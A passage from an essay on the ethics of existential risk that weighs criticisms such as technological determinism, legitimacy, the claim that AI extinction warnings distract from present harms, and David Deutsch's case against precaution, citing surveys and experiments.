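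Cremer and Kemp also accuse existential risk studies of technological determinism, the belief that people cannot do much to stop a technology from developing. Researchers who believe this will concentrate on making dangerous technologies safer and rarely consider stopping them. These researchers may also recommend extreme responses that do more harm than good. Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk", and Bostrom's panopticon would be an obvious example.

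One answer is that a rare view can still be true. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but they object to relying on one such view when its mistakes could affect everyone. Their objection seems correct, particularly where the view recommends sacrifices that most people would refuse.

A better answer is that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on the disputed beliefs. Even on a person-affecting view, the deaths of everyone now alive are reason enough to prevent extinction, which would also end every nation, religion and tradition that people hope to pass on. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity does not depend on maximising well-being either.

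Public opinion gives this answer some support. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students. They generally thought that people should prevent human extinction, but most did not share Parfit's judgement that the greatest difference lies between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. They seem to have thought mainly about the immediate deaths. More participants considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good.

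The survey therefore supports acting to prevent extinction, but it doesn't support treating extinction as an infinite loss or as far worse than any other disaster. It also covered only two rich countries. The legitimacy objection remains strong against the other half of the definition, the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, because people disagree about which prospects are worth having. They might agree that a permanent worldwide tyranny would be a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a permanent end to technological progress would be one.

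Governments could avoid some of this disagreement by aiming first to prevent extinction and disasters that kill a large part of the population, without adopting a theory about the ideal future. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how such disasters happen from the ethics of why they matter, and giving ordinary people a larger part in judging the risks. A citizens' assembly, for example, could hear from experts and then say how much risk is acceptable from a new line of research.

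A public vote alone cannot make a global risk legitimate. Voters in one country can approve an experiment that endangers people in every other country, and a majority might accept a risk because its members expect most of the benefits. These problems are reasons to include more people in the decision rather than leave it to experts.

The complaint that the discussion leaves out stopping a technology is less accurate than it used to be. Biologists have called for a halt to mirror life, and in November 2026, VOA reported, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Whether or not a ban is wise, the belief that technological development is inevitable is a poor reason not to discuss one.

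### Attention to present harms

Many critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms technology already causes. They mostly make this argument about AI, whose current harms include biased decisions, false information and the loss of privacy. The companies that cause these harms may benefit from a debate about remote disasters, because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts politicians from the current harms.

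Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis, restate this objection as two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has these effects:

- It increases excitement about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and use them to advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
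- Politicians concentrate on laws about possible future developments.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of present AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so Swoboda and colleagues examine the evidence for both.

They find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the growth in investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and that the rapid growth that followed made people worry about extinction. More investment would also not necessarily distract from present problems, because some of the money could pay for work on them. Many executives signed a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but so did academics, politicians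 and members of civil society groups.

These replies weaken the claim about investment more than the claim about politics. A company can take advantage of a debate it did not start, and a statement with many kinds of signatories can still help executives get meetings with ministers. But critics would need evidence that politicians neglected present harms because of the warnings.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the objection in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported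 how much various risks concerned them.

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. If people had a fixed amount of worry, that concern should have fallen. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction objection, in which thinking about one danger makes people forget another. They do not test the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also express concern about everything without having to choose, whereas legislatures have limited time, newspapers limited space and funders limited money. A closer test would be whether laws, articles and grants on present harms became less common when public discussion of extinction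 increased.

Even if warnings about extinction divert some attention, the diversion could be justified. A 1% chance of extinction over a century amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among today's population, or 800,000 a year. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. On these figures, both dangers deserve serious but not exclusive attention. If the chance of extinction were a thousand times smaller, it would amount to 800 expected deaths a year, and the critics would have a much better case that extinction gets too much attention.

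Some measures reduce everyday harms and also help prevent extreme disasters. Inspectors with access to a company's AI models could check them for bias as well as for the ability to help people build weapons, and disease monitoring is useful in every ordinary flu season. The conflict is sharper for measures that help only in an extreme disaster, such as underground refuges. People who recommend those have to explain why the money would not do more good elsewhere.

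### The danger of stopping

The physicist David Deutsch raises a different objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks that all evils result from a lack of knowledge. In his view, people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how, so they could learn to cure disease, end poverty and stop the next asteroid. They will always face new problems, and the danger is that they won't learn fast enough to solve them. A society that stops creating knowledge becomes helpless against problems it doesn't yet understand.

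Deutsch calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism". Like Sunstein, he points out that holding back technology is dangerous too. A ban on a risky line of biology research, for example, might stop scientists from discovering a treatment needed in the next pandemic, and nobody would know the ban had done so.

He also distrusts forecasts of catastrophe, because the future depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Anyone estimating civilisation's chance of surviving the century has to leave out most of what will determine it. Such forecasts are also biased towards pessimism, because dangers are easier to imagine than the knowledge that will remove them.

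The last point is a fair warning about the estimates behind premise 1, but it applies equally to optimism. If nobody can predict what people will discover, nobody can predict that they will find a defence in time. Deutsch does not claim that success is guaranteed. The laws of physics may allow a cure for every engineered virus, but a cure that takes ten years to develop would come too late for the victims of a virus that spreads in ten weeks.

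Deutsch's account of how knowledge grows also gives a reason for caution. He thinks people learn by trial and error, which cannot work if an error kills everyone. A rule that keeps a dangerous experiment in one secure laboratory may slow learning a little, but it protects the people who do the learning.

His objection is therefore strong against a general halt to research, but much weaker against limits on particular experiments or on who may use a dangerous technique. Governments can check DNA orders, for example, without stopping biological research. The objection also adds to the case against the panopticon, because people who are afraid to criticise their government will find fewer of its mistakes and may be equally reluctant to question the scientific advice on which their safety depends.
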